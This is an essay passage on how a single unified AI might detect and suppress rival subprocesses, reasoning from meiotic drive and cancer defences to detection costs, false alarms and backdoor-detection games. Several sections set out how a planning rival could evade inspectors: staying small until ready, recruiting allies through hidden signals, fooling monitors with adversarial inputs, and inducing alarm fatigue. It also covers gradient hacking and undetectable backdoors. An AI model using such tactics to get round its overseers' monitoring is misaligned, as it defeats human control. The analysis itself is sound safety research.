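Genomes and bodies have policed their own parts for hundreds of millions of years, while no unified AI has ever had to. The genes in a genome mostly depend on the same organism to reproduce, and the cells in a body mostly work for a few reproductive cells. In both, a part can sometimes multiply at the expense of the whole. These conflicts are evidence about AI only by analogy, because genes and cells do not plan, and neither do the defences against them.

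### Genes that get more than their fair half

Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an even chance of reaching each offspring. A meiotic driver is a gene or block of genes that reaches more than half the offspring, usually by disabling or outcompeting the eggs, sperm or spores that lack it.

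The best-known example in mammals is the t-haplotype of house mice, a block of genes on chromosome 17. A male with one copy passes it to 90 to 100 percent of his offspring. The block seems to disrupt the signals that control swimming in all his sperm, then partly restore them in the sperm that carry it. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, so the block never spreads to every mouse, but in some populations about 30 percent of mice have it.

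A driver can do a lot of harm and still spread. Suppose it reaches a share (1 + t)/2 of its carriers' offspring but reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction c. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, show that it spreads from rarity if

c < t(1 − c).

A driver that is passed to 90 percent of offspring has t = 0.8, so it can spread even if its carriers have 44 percent fewer offspring.

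Biologists long treated such genes as curiosities. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) concludes that drive is more common and widespread than people had supposed. Researchers have found it in plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals, and Presgraves and colleagues expect many more cases because drive is easy to miss. A driver may be weak or have no visible effect, every member of the species may already have it, or other genes may suppress it. Biologists find some drivers only when they cross two populations and the offspring inherit the driver without its suppressor.

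### The parliament of genes

In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called Dox on the X chromosome disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are female. This skew rarely appears in nature because another gene, Nmy, silences Dox. Nmy is an altered copy of Dox that produces short RNAs, which match Dox's RNA and so stop it from working. Presgraves and colleagues describe suppressors in maize and yeast that also derive from the selfish genetic elements they suppress. A unified AI might similarly build a detector from a captured rival.

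The biologist Egbert Leigh explained in 1971 why suppressors should be common. Genes on other chromosomes gain nothing from the drive but are passed on less often when it harms the organism, so selection favours any of them that happens to suppress it. These genes far outnumber the driver and its neighbours. Leigh compared this to a parliament in which the majority unites against a member who pursues a private advantage.

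Scott and West tested the idea with mathematical models and simulations. They considered genes that gain by distorting some trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. Following Leigh, they call the genes that benefit from a distortion the cabal and the rest of the genome the commonwealth. A suppressor spreads if it costs the organism less than the distortion does. Weak distorters can therefore survive, but they do little damage, while strong ones provoke suppression. Distorters also tend to evolve towards greater strength until suppression becomes worthwhile. Over long periods, the average distortion is about

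k × θ/(1 − θ) × (rate at which distorters arise)/(rate at which suppressors arise),

where k is the full effect of an unsuppressed distorter and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. In women, the genes that would gain from an excess of daughters make up about 4 percent of the genome. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion is then about 4 percent of its full strength. The size of the genome makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

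This is encouraging for a system with many loyal parts and few rivals, but the model leaves out drivers like the t-haplotype, which gain by disabling competing sperm rather than by distorting a trait. Biologists know of no clear suppressor of the t-haplotype, although it is ancient, and Presgraves and colleagues say that nobody knows why some drivers provoke suppressors and others do not. A rival that plans could also avoid the mistake that defeats distorters in the model by keeping its effects too small to be worth suppressing until it was ready to act. It could enlarge its cabal by offering other parts a share of the gains.

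Suppression often leaves the driver in place. Scott and West found that a distorter eventually disappears if its suppressor is active only when the distorter is present, but becomes harmless and can persist indefinitely if the suppressor is always active. Persistence is dangerous because, as the hybrid crosses show, mixing two populations can release drivers that each had under control. A unified AI could release a rival in the same way if it merged two lineages of copies or removed an old safeguard that seemed to do nothing.

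### Shuffling and gradient hacking

During meiosis, paired chromosomes also swap stretches of DNA, a process called recombination. Many drivers depend on several genes working together, such as one that harms sperm and another that protects the sperm carrying the driver. Recombination can separate these genes, and a chromosome that carries the harmful gene without the protective one destroys itself. Long-lived drivers in mice, maize, flies and fungi have acquired inversions, which are flipped stretches of chromosome that largely prevent swapping. The t-haplotype has five of these inversions. Inversions also make selection less efficient, so harmful mutations build up in the flipped stretches.

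In *Genes did misalignment first*, Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, calls recombination the major genetic alignment technology. Recombination changes a gene's partners every generation, so a gene can succeed in the long run only by contributing to a healthy organism. Elmore compares this to bringing new people into existing roles in a company. A unified AI could reassign inspectors at random, or exchange components between copies, so that no two parts could rely on working together. Parts that repeatedly resisted separation would deserve a closer look, as inversions do in a genome. But a rival that can plan could use hidden signals to find its allies again, and moving it around would give it access to more of the system.

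Elmore also compares meiotic drive with gradient hacking, in which part of an AI protects itself from training. A circuit that happens to resist rewriting resembles a driver because it persists through its effect on the selection process rather than by being useful. Elmore expects such circuits mainly in parts of a network that updates cannot reach, or where a disturbance would raise the loss. The closest comparison for a mesa-optimizer that deliberately protects its goal is cancer, whose cells resist signals to die and evade the immune system. Elmore presents these comparisons as speculation and notes that gradient descent has no direct equivalent of recombination.

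The comparison with drive works better for some kinds of training than for others. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a driver can spread along with thousands of useful genes. Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately, so Conjecture argues that a harmful subnetwork could not persist just because the rest of the network is useful. Drive more closely resembles what can happen in systems that keep or discard whole programs based on their scores. In EURISKO, rule H59 gained credit by adding its name to other rules' discoveries, much as a driver gains offspring. The comparison between cancer and a planning mesa-optimizer is weaker because cancer has no foresight.

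### How bodies hold back cancer

Cancer begins when mutations let a cell escape the limits on its division. The body has several layers of defence. Most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and many stop dividing when neighbouring cells crowd them. A cell with damaged DNA can destroy itself, a process called apoptosis. Immune cells kill some of the abnormal cells that these defences miss.

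Species differ in which layers of cancer defence they have strengthened. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* (Erten, Tollis and Kokko, 2025) gives elephants and naked mole-rats as examples. Elephants have multiple copies of TP53, a gene that helps trigger apoptosis, and their damaged cells destroy themselves more readily. Naked mole-rats' skin cells are unusually sensitive to crowding. Neither defence requires the body to work out what a faulty cell would do. A unified AI could likewise limit how often a part may copy itself, or shut down any part that fails an integrity check, without understanding the part's goal. It would lose some harmless parts, as an elephant must lose some cells that would never have become cancerous.

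Cancer also has a handicap that many internal rivals would not share. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains that a cancer evolves for only part of one lifetime and normally dies with its host. The next cancer has to start again, while the defences have had many generations to improve. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams do spread between animals, and these have evolved ways to avoid their hosts' defences. A rival that left instructions or copies of itself for its successors would be more like these cancers. Rivals inside a unified AI that never died would also escape the limit that a host's death normally puts on cancer.

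### Do larger animals get more cancer?

If one faulty cell is enough to start a cancer, and each of a body's C cells has a chance p of becoming cancerous, the chance that the animal gets cancer is

1 − (1 − p)^C.

*Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) gives an example in which each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming cancerous. About 1 percent of animals with 10,000 cells would then get cancer, and nearly all animals with three million cells would. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet they do not get vastly more cancer. This is Peto's paradox, which the epidemiologist Richard Peto described in 1977.

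*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. It found more cancer in larger species and concluded that the paradox was false. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) replied that Peto had never claimed there was no increase, and that the puzzle was why the increase is so small. Simons made the same objection and estimated from Butler and colleagues' results that the share of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5 to 7 percent as body mass increases about 3,000-fold. If every cell had the same risk, that increase in mass would take the share from 2.5 percent to practically 100 percent.

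The critics seem to be right about what Peto meant, but both sides agree that large animals have better defences per cell, which is the most important point here. Butler and colleagues found less cancer than expected in birds and mammals whose body size had evolved quickly. They estimate that this rapid evolution reduced the predicted cancer rate of Asian elephants by 56 percent, to about that of an animal a tenth of their size. Compton and colleagues question the analysis because it counts rapid shrinking as well as rapid growth, and because defences might lag behind when a lineage's body size increases quickly.

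Within a species, size does raise the risk of cancer. Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that taller people get more cancer than shorter people. Growing larger doesn't improve an individual's defences, but selection can improve a species' defences over many generations. A unified AI that grew to 1,000 times as many parts would need to cut the risk per part by a factor of about 1,000 to keep the expected number of rivals the same. Elephants and whales are evidence that large reductions in risk are possible when the faults, like cancer cells, do not plan.

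### Starting again from one cell

Most animals begin life as a single cell. Howe and colleagues describe this single-cell bottleneck as a way of keeping cells' interests aligned. All the cells of a new body start with the same genes, so a muscle cell that never reproduces still passes on its genes through the eggs or sperm. Mutant cells appear as the body grows, but because each body in the next generation also starts from a single cell, mutant and non-mutant cells end up in different bodies. A body that grows from an uncooperative cell contains only uncooperative cells and competes poorly with other bodies.

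Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested this with the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. Its colonies can fuse, so nuclei from different spores can share one body. They grew eight lines of a normal strain and eight of a mutant that could not fuse, transferring spores to fresh food 31 times. In every line that could fuse, strains arose that invested less in shared growth and took resources from their partners. On average, these lines produced a third as many spores as their ancestor. Spore production did not change significantly in the lines that could not fuse, although some of them contained a few low-yield strains that may have lived on substances leaking from their neighbours.

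The size of the bottleneck matters too. In *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, Brockhurst (2007) repeatedly reduced bacterial populations to between a thousand and a hundred million cells, and uncooperative bacteria were more common when more cells survived. But a tight bottleneck isn't necessary. Some laboratory strains of flatworm have for decades reproduced only by splitting in two, and Howe and colleagues report that they seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually.

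Many animals add a second protection by setting aside, early in development, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A mutation in a liver cell then cannot reach the next generation. A unified AI could similarly create new copies only from a small, isolated lineage that its working copies could not alter.

Restoring many copies of an AI from one checkpoint resembles the single-cell bottleneck in animal development, but it lacks the competition between individuals that makes the bottleneck safe. An animal that develops from a corrupt cell is corrupt in every cell, and the species survives because other animals leave more offspring. If a unified AI restarted every copy from a corrupt checkpoint, it would have no healthy competitors to replace it.

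### One whole with no population behind it

Natural defences do not have to succeed in every organism. Suppose each system has a 1 percent chance per century of losing control to one of its parts. A large population of such systems can survive indefinitely because the others replace the losses, but a single system has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries and about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000. The biological record is also biased towards success, because lineages that lost such conflicts badly enough are extinct and biologists mostly study the survivors.

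A population is also how nature finds out which defences work. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay that applies evolutionary theory to AI, explains that chance hides small differences in reproductive success. In a simple model, selection can act reliably on a difference s only if

|s| × N ≥ 1,

where N is the effective size of the population. Among 10,000 organisms, a selfish part can therefore persist if it reduces its carrier's success by less than about 0.01 percent. The fewer the wholes, the more harm their parts can do before selection acts. With only one whole, selection between wholes cannot correct anything.

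Defences can also decay once selection stops maintaining them. Erten and colleagues modelled the ancestors of birds as they shrank from about 220 kilograms to less than one. Smaller bodies needed less protection from cancer, so defences with biological drawbacks weakened in the model whenever mutations were frequent enough. A unified AI that tuned itself for efficiency could similarly weaken an inspector that had found nothing for a thousand years.

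But a unified AI would have advantages that evolution lacks. Cancer depends heavily on mutations, many of which arise when cells copy their DNA, whereas digital error correction can make copying almost perfect. An AI that understood the danger could also keep a defence because it might be useful later, which evolution cannot do. It could build practice rivals in isolation and test its defences on them before it needed them, whereas elephants presumably got their extra copies of TP53 only after many generations in which some animals died of cancer.

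A unified AI could create its own population by running isolated copies with different defences and keeping those that worked best. Something would then have to judge the results, and a rival could corrupt the judge or learn to pass its tests. Natural selection has no judge to corrupt, because the organisms that leave more descendants become more common.

Foresight and exact copying probably outweigh the lack of a population when the threat is random damage or a pattern that can't plan. They help less against a rival that can, because it would have foresight too, and one defeat could be permanent. Keeping several complete copies that can't alter one another would give some protection, since a healthy copy could replace a failed one. But the copies would have to be independent enough to resist a corrupt copy's orders, and they might then no longer be a single unified AI.

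## What does self-policing cost?

Every defence against internal rivals takes something the system could have used for its goals. Elephants, for example, lose some healthy cells to their cancer defences. A unified AI would lose computing time, knowledge and some of its loyal parts. Good design might avoid these losses, or it might only reduce them.

### Why an efficient agent might need an immune system

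Jessica Taylor took up this question in February 2017, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in two short theoretical posts that use the older word "daemon" for a rival optimizer. The first, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, was fairly reassuring, because an ideal agent could learn whatever its subagents had worked out, so none of them would know anything that it didn't. But Taylor also thought that simulating agents with different values might be the most efficient way to work out some facts, even facts unrelated to those agents, and that the main agent might be unable to absorb what those agents knew.

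Twelve days later, Taylor concluded that the reassuring argument probably fails in some cases, so maximally efficient agents will contain daemons and spend part of their resources on an "immune system" against them. In Taylor's rough model, an agent is a tree with its main goal at the top. Below it are subagents with subgoals, which have subagents of their own. Each level adds another chance for the goal to become corrupted.

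The resources spent on self-policing might not put an agent at a disadvantage. Taylor's analogy is a whale with cancer. The cancer can take over the whale, but it can't then gather food. Any organism that lived as whales do but pursued other goals would need its own defences against cancer. Likewise, a daemon that took over an agent would need an immune system or fall to daemons of its own. Every lasting agent has to police itself, so the need to do so doesn't favour one set of goals over another. Taylor acknowledged that this was not a formal argument. It also offers little reassurance about a unified AI, because it explains why cancer doesn't threaten whales as a group but not how a particular whale can survive it.

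One reader replied that the takeovers might never end. If agents gain as much on average by taking over others as they lose to their own daemons, they could accept the losses. Those that spent resources on an immune system might then lose out to those that didn't. The surviving values would be whichever ones efficient daemons tend to have. The reader thought that policing probably took too few resources to make this an unrecoverable problem at present.

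Another reader doubted that a well-built mind would develop sophisticated daemons at all, arguing that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover and that it would be silly to call an optical illusion a daemon. This is a fair point about parts with a narrow job, but it doesn't cover parts that must plan across many subjects. The resources needed for policing may therefore depend on how much work the AI can give to narrow parts.

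An immune system can also guard against the wrong attacks. Taylor's example is an agent that cares only about an idealized mathematical world but runs on ordinary hardware. It would defend itself against subagents corrupted by approximations in its calculations, but ignore "row hammer" attacks, which access one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Putting more effort into its calculations would not protect its memory.

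### Security at every level

Taylor also worried that these costs add up across levels. The world might spend 10 percent more on security so that no nation can take it over, each nation might do the same to guard against its cities, each city to guard against individuals, and so on down to the structures inside a cell. Total spending on security would then rise by far more than 10 percent.

How much the total budget grows depends on what the 10 percent is a percentage of. Suppose that the useful work costs 1 and the system has L levels. If each level adds a tenth of the original budget, the total is

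1 + 0.1L.

If each level adds a tenth of everything beneath it, including the security there, the total is

1.1^L.

With ten levels, the fixed addition doubles the budget, while compounding multiplies it by about 2.6. With 50 levels, the fixed addition multiplies the budget by 6, and compounding multiplies it by about 117.

A hierarchy rarely needs that many levels, because one part can supervise several others. If each part supervises ten, six levels are enough for a million parts, and the total is 1.6 with the fixed addition or about 1.8 with compounding. With the fixed addition, the total grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, much like von Neumann's overhead for random errors. With compounding, it grows as a small power of that number, which eventually becomes much larger than the logarithm.

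If rivals can plan, the overhead of inspection seems more likely to compound across levels than to be a fixed addition. Such rivals have reason to target the inspectors, so each level has to examine the inspectors below it as well as the parts that do useful work. A fixed addition would be realistic if the inspectors were simple, verified programs, but a program that can understand trained networks is unlikely to be simple.

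A constant 10 percent may be too pessimistic, since a higher level can check samples instead of repeating every inspection. If the lowest level adds 10 percent and each higher level adds half the percentage of the level below it, the total stays under 1.22 however many levels there are. But the top levels, where a rival could do the most harm, then get the lightest checks.

### Most alarms would be false

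Suppose that a unified AI has a million subprocesses, ten of which are rivals. Its detector catches 99 percent of rivals and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent parts. On average it flags 9.9 rivals and about 1,000 innocent parts, so the chance that an alarm is right is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or roughly one in a hundred.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), described the same problem in programs that look for computer intruders. The paper's example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would have to flag no more than one innocent record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. With the same false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70 percent of intrusions would still be right in 58 percent of its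 alarms. The false-alarm rate affects the share of correct alarms much more than the detection rate does because innocent records are so numerous. In the example of the unified AI, catching every rival would leave that share at about one in a hundred, while cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 100 would raise it to about half.

OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests.

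If the AI deleted every part that set off an alarm, it would destroy about 100 innocent parts for each rival. If the detector's mistakes were random, daily scans would make this worse, because 63 percent of innocent parts would set off at least one false alarm within 1,000 days. If the detector instead made the same mistakes every time, the AI would keep losing the same unusual kinds of parts, perhaps including some of its most original ones.

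Deleting every flagged part could still be rational. If an alarm has a 1 percent chance of being right, removing the part is worthwhile when leaving a rival in place would do more than 99 times as much harm as losing a harmless part. The risk of a takeover could easily make the harm that large.

Ignoring the alarms is dangerous too. Axelsson cites research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting a warning system well before half its alarms are false. Security experts have long known that the best time to get past an alarm is during normal operation, when the guards are used to false ones. A unified AI needn't get tired or careless, but a rival could make innocent parts look suspicious until the AI raised its threshold for acting.

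The AI would do better to treat the first alarm as a reason to look more closely. Forethought suggests moving to more demanding tests gradually, depending on prior information and the results of less demanding ones. With about 1,010 suspects among a million parts, the AI could put 1,000 times as much effort into each suspect as it put into each part in the original scan, and only about double its total effort. If this closer test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first scan's, it would leave about ten rivals and one innocent part. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a part that looks odd in one test may look odd in another.

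*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses another option, waiting a calculated time after an alarm before acting. In simulations, a simple version did better than common policies such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting is riskier when the suspect part may need only one chance, so a unified AI would have to isolate that part in the meantime and do without its work.

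### What each tool uses up

The five tools use up different things, and each creates something new for a rival to attack.

| Tool | Computation | Lost learning | Slower improvement | New point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading internals | High: describing a part can take more than running it | Little, apart from false alarms | Excludes designs that the inspector cannot read | A corrupt inspector |
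| Restoring checkpoints | Low for saving, higher with inspections | Everything since the clean copy | Repeats earlier work | The archive and the program that restores it |
| Retraining | Moderate, but high when starting from scratch | Some useful abilities | May exclude strategies that the overseer cannot follow | A teacher that passes on its traits |
| Limits on self-modification | Low for the core, high for tests and proofs | Little | Rejects good changes that the core cannot verify | An outdated core or its update mechanism |
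| Redundant copies | One full share per copy | Little | New ideas need a majority | The vote counter |

Some of these overheads multiply when the AI combines tools. Suppose it runs seven copies of every part, uses as much computation to inspect each copy as to run it, and loses a tenth of its time to checkpoints. Then 0.9/(7 × 2), or about 6 percent, of its computation produces new results. It could save a great deal of computation by reserving this combination for decisions it can't undo.

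### Does a system without competitors need to be efficient?

A company that spent 94 percent of its resources on policing itself would soon lose to a less careful competitor. Forethought argues that a dominant institution can avoid this problem by preventing anyone from using rival AI systems. It could then use "highly inefficient methods", such as spending a lot of time understanding a single system's thinking. It could also begin with enough protection for a few decades and add more as it learned how.

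Forethought calculates that such an institution could assign an AI to watch each human being using only a small fraction of its total capacity, because it would have far more AI systems than there are people. Self-policing takes a larger share because the AI has to watch its own capacity. If every part had a watcher of equal size, watching would take up half of the system.

Even so, an AI that wanted to maximize its total output might choose to police itself. If it has a 1 percent chance per century of losing control to a rival, it lasts 100 centuries on average. If policing cuts that risk to a tenth, it lasts 1,000 centuries, so it could give up 90 percent of its output per century and still produce as much in total. This assumes that devoting more resources to policing reduces the risk by that much, which nobody has shown for rivals that plan.

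Even without competitors, an AI would still have some need to adapt. It would probably have plenty of time to deal with natural threats. Forethought cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ending human civilization this century, and an AI with nuclear power and backups around the world would be harder to destroy. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years, and the Sun will swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. Even if self-policing made the AI 20 times slower, it could still leave Earth in time.

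An alien civilization is a less predictable danger. Forethought expects first contact to be billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour alien life, but by then the aliens might be stronger than the AI. An AI that had limited its own technology for safety could lose everything it had protected.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, argues more broadly for continued growth, on the grounds that goals favouring greater intelligence have a systematic advantage among competing agents. A singleton seems to be an exception. According to a reply under the post, a singleton may be possible but would still face errors, new problems and hostile physics. On this view, it would have to keep growing more intelligent or it would stagnate and break up into competing parts, as the Roman and British empires did. The comparison is weak because those empires had neighbours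 and relied on mortal people with interests of their own.

Distance may be a more serious problem. Nothing travels faster than light, so an AI that spread to other stars could not closely supervise its remote parts. It could send out machines that keep all their instructions in read-only memory, regularly wipe everything else, and destroy themselves if they detect a fault. These would hardly drift, but they couldn't learn from anything unexpected. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) predicts that flexible problem-solving will be needed mostly at a civilization's frontier, where a probe on a distant asteroid cannot wait for advice, and only rarely in its core. If so, strict policing would do little harm near a unified AI's centre, but the parts that needed the most freedom would also be the hardest to inspect.

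### Giving up learning

An AI that stopped learning could police itself with far fewer resources. It could reset all its parts every day, because restoring an old copy loses nothing if that copy already contains all the knowledge the system will ever use.

Forethought describes a cautious institution that avoids troublesome arguments. It could build weak AI systems to recognize such arguments and keep them away from its other AI systems. If the institution also halted philosophy, an incoherent set of values could survive because nobody examined it closely. If it stopped all technological and social change, it would never meet a dilemma it hadn't considered in advance. Forethought is especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because this is compatible with complete stagnation.

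A system that stagnated too early might never develop the technology to leave Earth. It would also lose the chance to discover that its goals rested on a mistake. It still wouldn't be fully safe, because any dormant rival in the original copies would remain, and the inspectors would never get better at finding it.

### Resetting and testing minds that may have interests

A system that stopped doing philosophy might never find out whether its own parts have interests. Forethought warns that resets and some kinds of tests might wrong AI systems. Both would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds. AI minds might be different enough that the same treatment would not harm them, and it may be possible to design them that way.

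The problem is clearest for brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman imagined groups of related emulations that would each sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. The group would establish their loyalty through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. Members could consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values diverged. In a passage quoted in Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces each worker after a short period. This consent is of doubtful value, since the group would choose which minds to copy partly for their willingness to give it.

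Retraining and restrictions raise similar questions. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that AI systems may soon have welfare, and that reinforcement learning and restrictions on their behaviour could harm them. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) see a tension between aligning AI systems and treating them ethically. The most obvious way to avoid it is not to create systems that merit moral consideration, but they warn that this may be unrealistic.

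If a unified AI's subprocesses had interests, acting on every alarm in the earlier example would mean deleting about 1,000 innocent minds to remove ten rivals. Staged crises might distress many more. The AI could instead suspend suspects, store copies of them, and later restore any that turned out to be innocent. But the archive would also contain the rivals, and a part that gained access could release them. An AI that gave no weight to its parts' interests would have no reason to take this precaution for their sake.

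## Can detection keep pace with a rival that adapts?

Even with all these defences in place, a unified AI has to stay ahead of a rival that studies them. The system starts with large advantages. It has far more computing power than any one of its parts, can read and edit every number inside them, and decides how to build and train them before any rival exists. It can also easily copy its parts for testing. Forethought illustrates the value of copies with the example of a digital human mind. Testers could hold thousands of separate conversations with copies of the person, put some under stress, alter the simulated brain chemistry of others, and train monitors to recognise lies from neural activity. Forethought expects these tests to reveal the person's goals very well, which is encouraging for AI unless human minds are unusually easy to read.

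The rival can evade detection through a single gap, so the system has to cover all of them. The rival may know the defences, because some parts of the system have to run them. It may also be as capable as the inspector, especially if both are copies of the same model. The system has to settle on its checks before the rival decides how to behave, so the rival can choose whatever the checks miss. Secret or randomly changing checks would help, but the parts that run them would still know about them.

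A rival could attack the inspector instead of hiding from it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, warned that every machine learning system of the time was vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to cause errors. This included systems with superhuman skill at a narrow task, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. An inspector might therefore be better than a suspect part at almost everything and still misread activations the part had arranged to fool it.

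### If the system knew everything its parts knew

The best protection against manipulation would be to know everything the manipulator knows. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can design the rocket itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may be excellent engineers, but they have their own goals, so their rocket might carry robots programmed to serve them.

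Taylor finds it odd that the agent would need to ask the aliens for advice. They exist only as a computation the agent runs, so in principle the agent could learn every fact they work out. It could then ignore their advice and pick the best design by its own standards. If a system knows everything a subprocess knows, the subprocess cannot manipulate it, whatever the subprocess's goals are.

This argument fails if the subprocess has information that the system cannot find without a lot of computation. Taylor's example uses a hash function, which turns any string of bits into a scrambled one. The only known way to find a string whose hash has a particular form is to try one string after another. Each rocket design is a string. The rocket works if the hash of its design begins with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the design itself begins with a 1. The agent would prefer a loyal rocket, but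 it cares more about having one that works. The subprocess has two working designs, one loyal and one treacherous, and sends only the treacherous one.

The agent can check almost instantly that the design works. To find a loyal alternative, it would have to try an average of about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) designs. At a billion billion tries per second, this would take about 40,000 years, so the agent accepts the treacherous rocket.

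Detection works perfectly in this example. The agent can see the 1 at the start of the design, but it has nothing better to choose. Taylor assumes that both sides choose each action only for what it causes. An agent that could bind itself to reject every treacherous design might do better, provided the subprocess prefers a loyal rocket to no rocket. A unified AI could put such a rule in its protected core, but it would have to go without the rocket if the subprocess refused to cooperate.

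The inspector might also find the loyal design in the subprocess's memory if the subprocess worked out both designs on the system's own hardware. A rival that expected this could search only among designs beginning with a 1, so it would never produce a loyal design for the inspector to find.

Taylor notes that logical inductors, which are not idealized agents, have a version of this problem. Logical inductors are theoretical algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among many small programs called traders. Some traders compute facts before the inductor does, and at first it can use those facts only through their trades. Taylor thinks it might be possible to design a reasoner that absorbs every fact computed anywhere inside it, but commenters on the post suspected that this would make the reasoner much slower. Suppose solving a problem properly takes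 2ⁿ steps, while a shortcut that nobody fully understands takes n². For n = 100, the shortcut takes 10,000 steps instead of about 10³⁰, but working out exactly what facts the shortcut relies on might take about as long as solving the problem without it.

### A game between attacker and defender

If the system cannot learn everything its parts know, it has to recognise bad behaviour when it happens. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that give yes-or-no answers:

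1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks an input x* from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a corrupt function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

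The defender can read the whole function and see its answers on other random inputs. It only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, not find it in advance. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the honest and corrupt cases look alike, leaving the defender to guess.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on ε and on how flexible the class of functions is. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

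max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means some quantity within constant factors of dε.

The defender wins by relearning the function. It takes a sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no corrupt ones, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the input it was given. It repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if the majority of predictions disagrees with the suspect function. In the proof by Christiano and colleagues, the defender loses at most about 15dε of the games if it repeats the procedure often enough. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1 in a million, that is 1.5 percent. Rarer corruption is easier to catch this way, because the defender can take larger samples that probably contain no corrupt answers.

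This guarantee is of little use for large networks, whose VC dimension d can grow with the number of weights. If d were a trillion, the guarantee would be no better than guessing unless ε were below about 1 in 30 trillion. The method also takes exponential time in general.

A defender with realistic computing power can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, but it can lose if the class is rich enough to allow obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. This result and the undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and others, 2022) both imply that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspector can detect every planted behaviour, even with full access to the weights.

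For some functions, however, defence takes much less work than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely, and that the honest and corrupt trees each ask ten questions before answering on the trigger. At least one input in 2²⁰, or about a million, gives the same replies as the trigger to all 20 questions, so the trees disagree on those inputs too. They can disagree on fewer inputs only if at least one tree asks more questions on the trigger. But in an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million leads to 30 or more questions. The defender can therefore count the questions and raise the alarm if there are too many.

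Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reached its answer. An inspector that reads internals would try something similar. But they also describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that defeats an obvious version of this approach. The corrupt formula differs from the honest one on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, but when the inputs are random, every gate in it receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. An inspector that watched the gates one by one would see nothing rare. Rewriting the formula in a simpler, equivalent form exposes the part that almost never activates.

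Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but they point out that a rival's trigger, unlike a backdoor's in their analysis, would not be random. It would depend on the rival's training and, if the rival plans, on its own choice. The relearning method may work only because the backdoor's trigger is random. The method also relies on learning, the kind of process that would have produced the rival.

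A unified AI, however, would know more than the defender in the game. The attacker's obfuscated function contains a secret key, and a defender who had the original key could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might help in a similar way against deceptive alignment. A unified AI could keep complete records of how it trained each part, though it would have to keep rivals from altering them.

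### What training alone can hide

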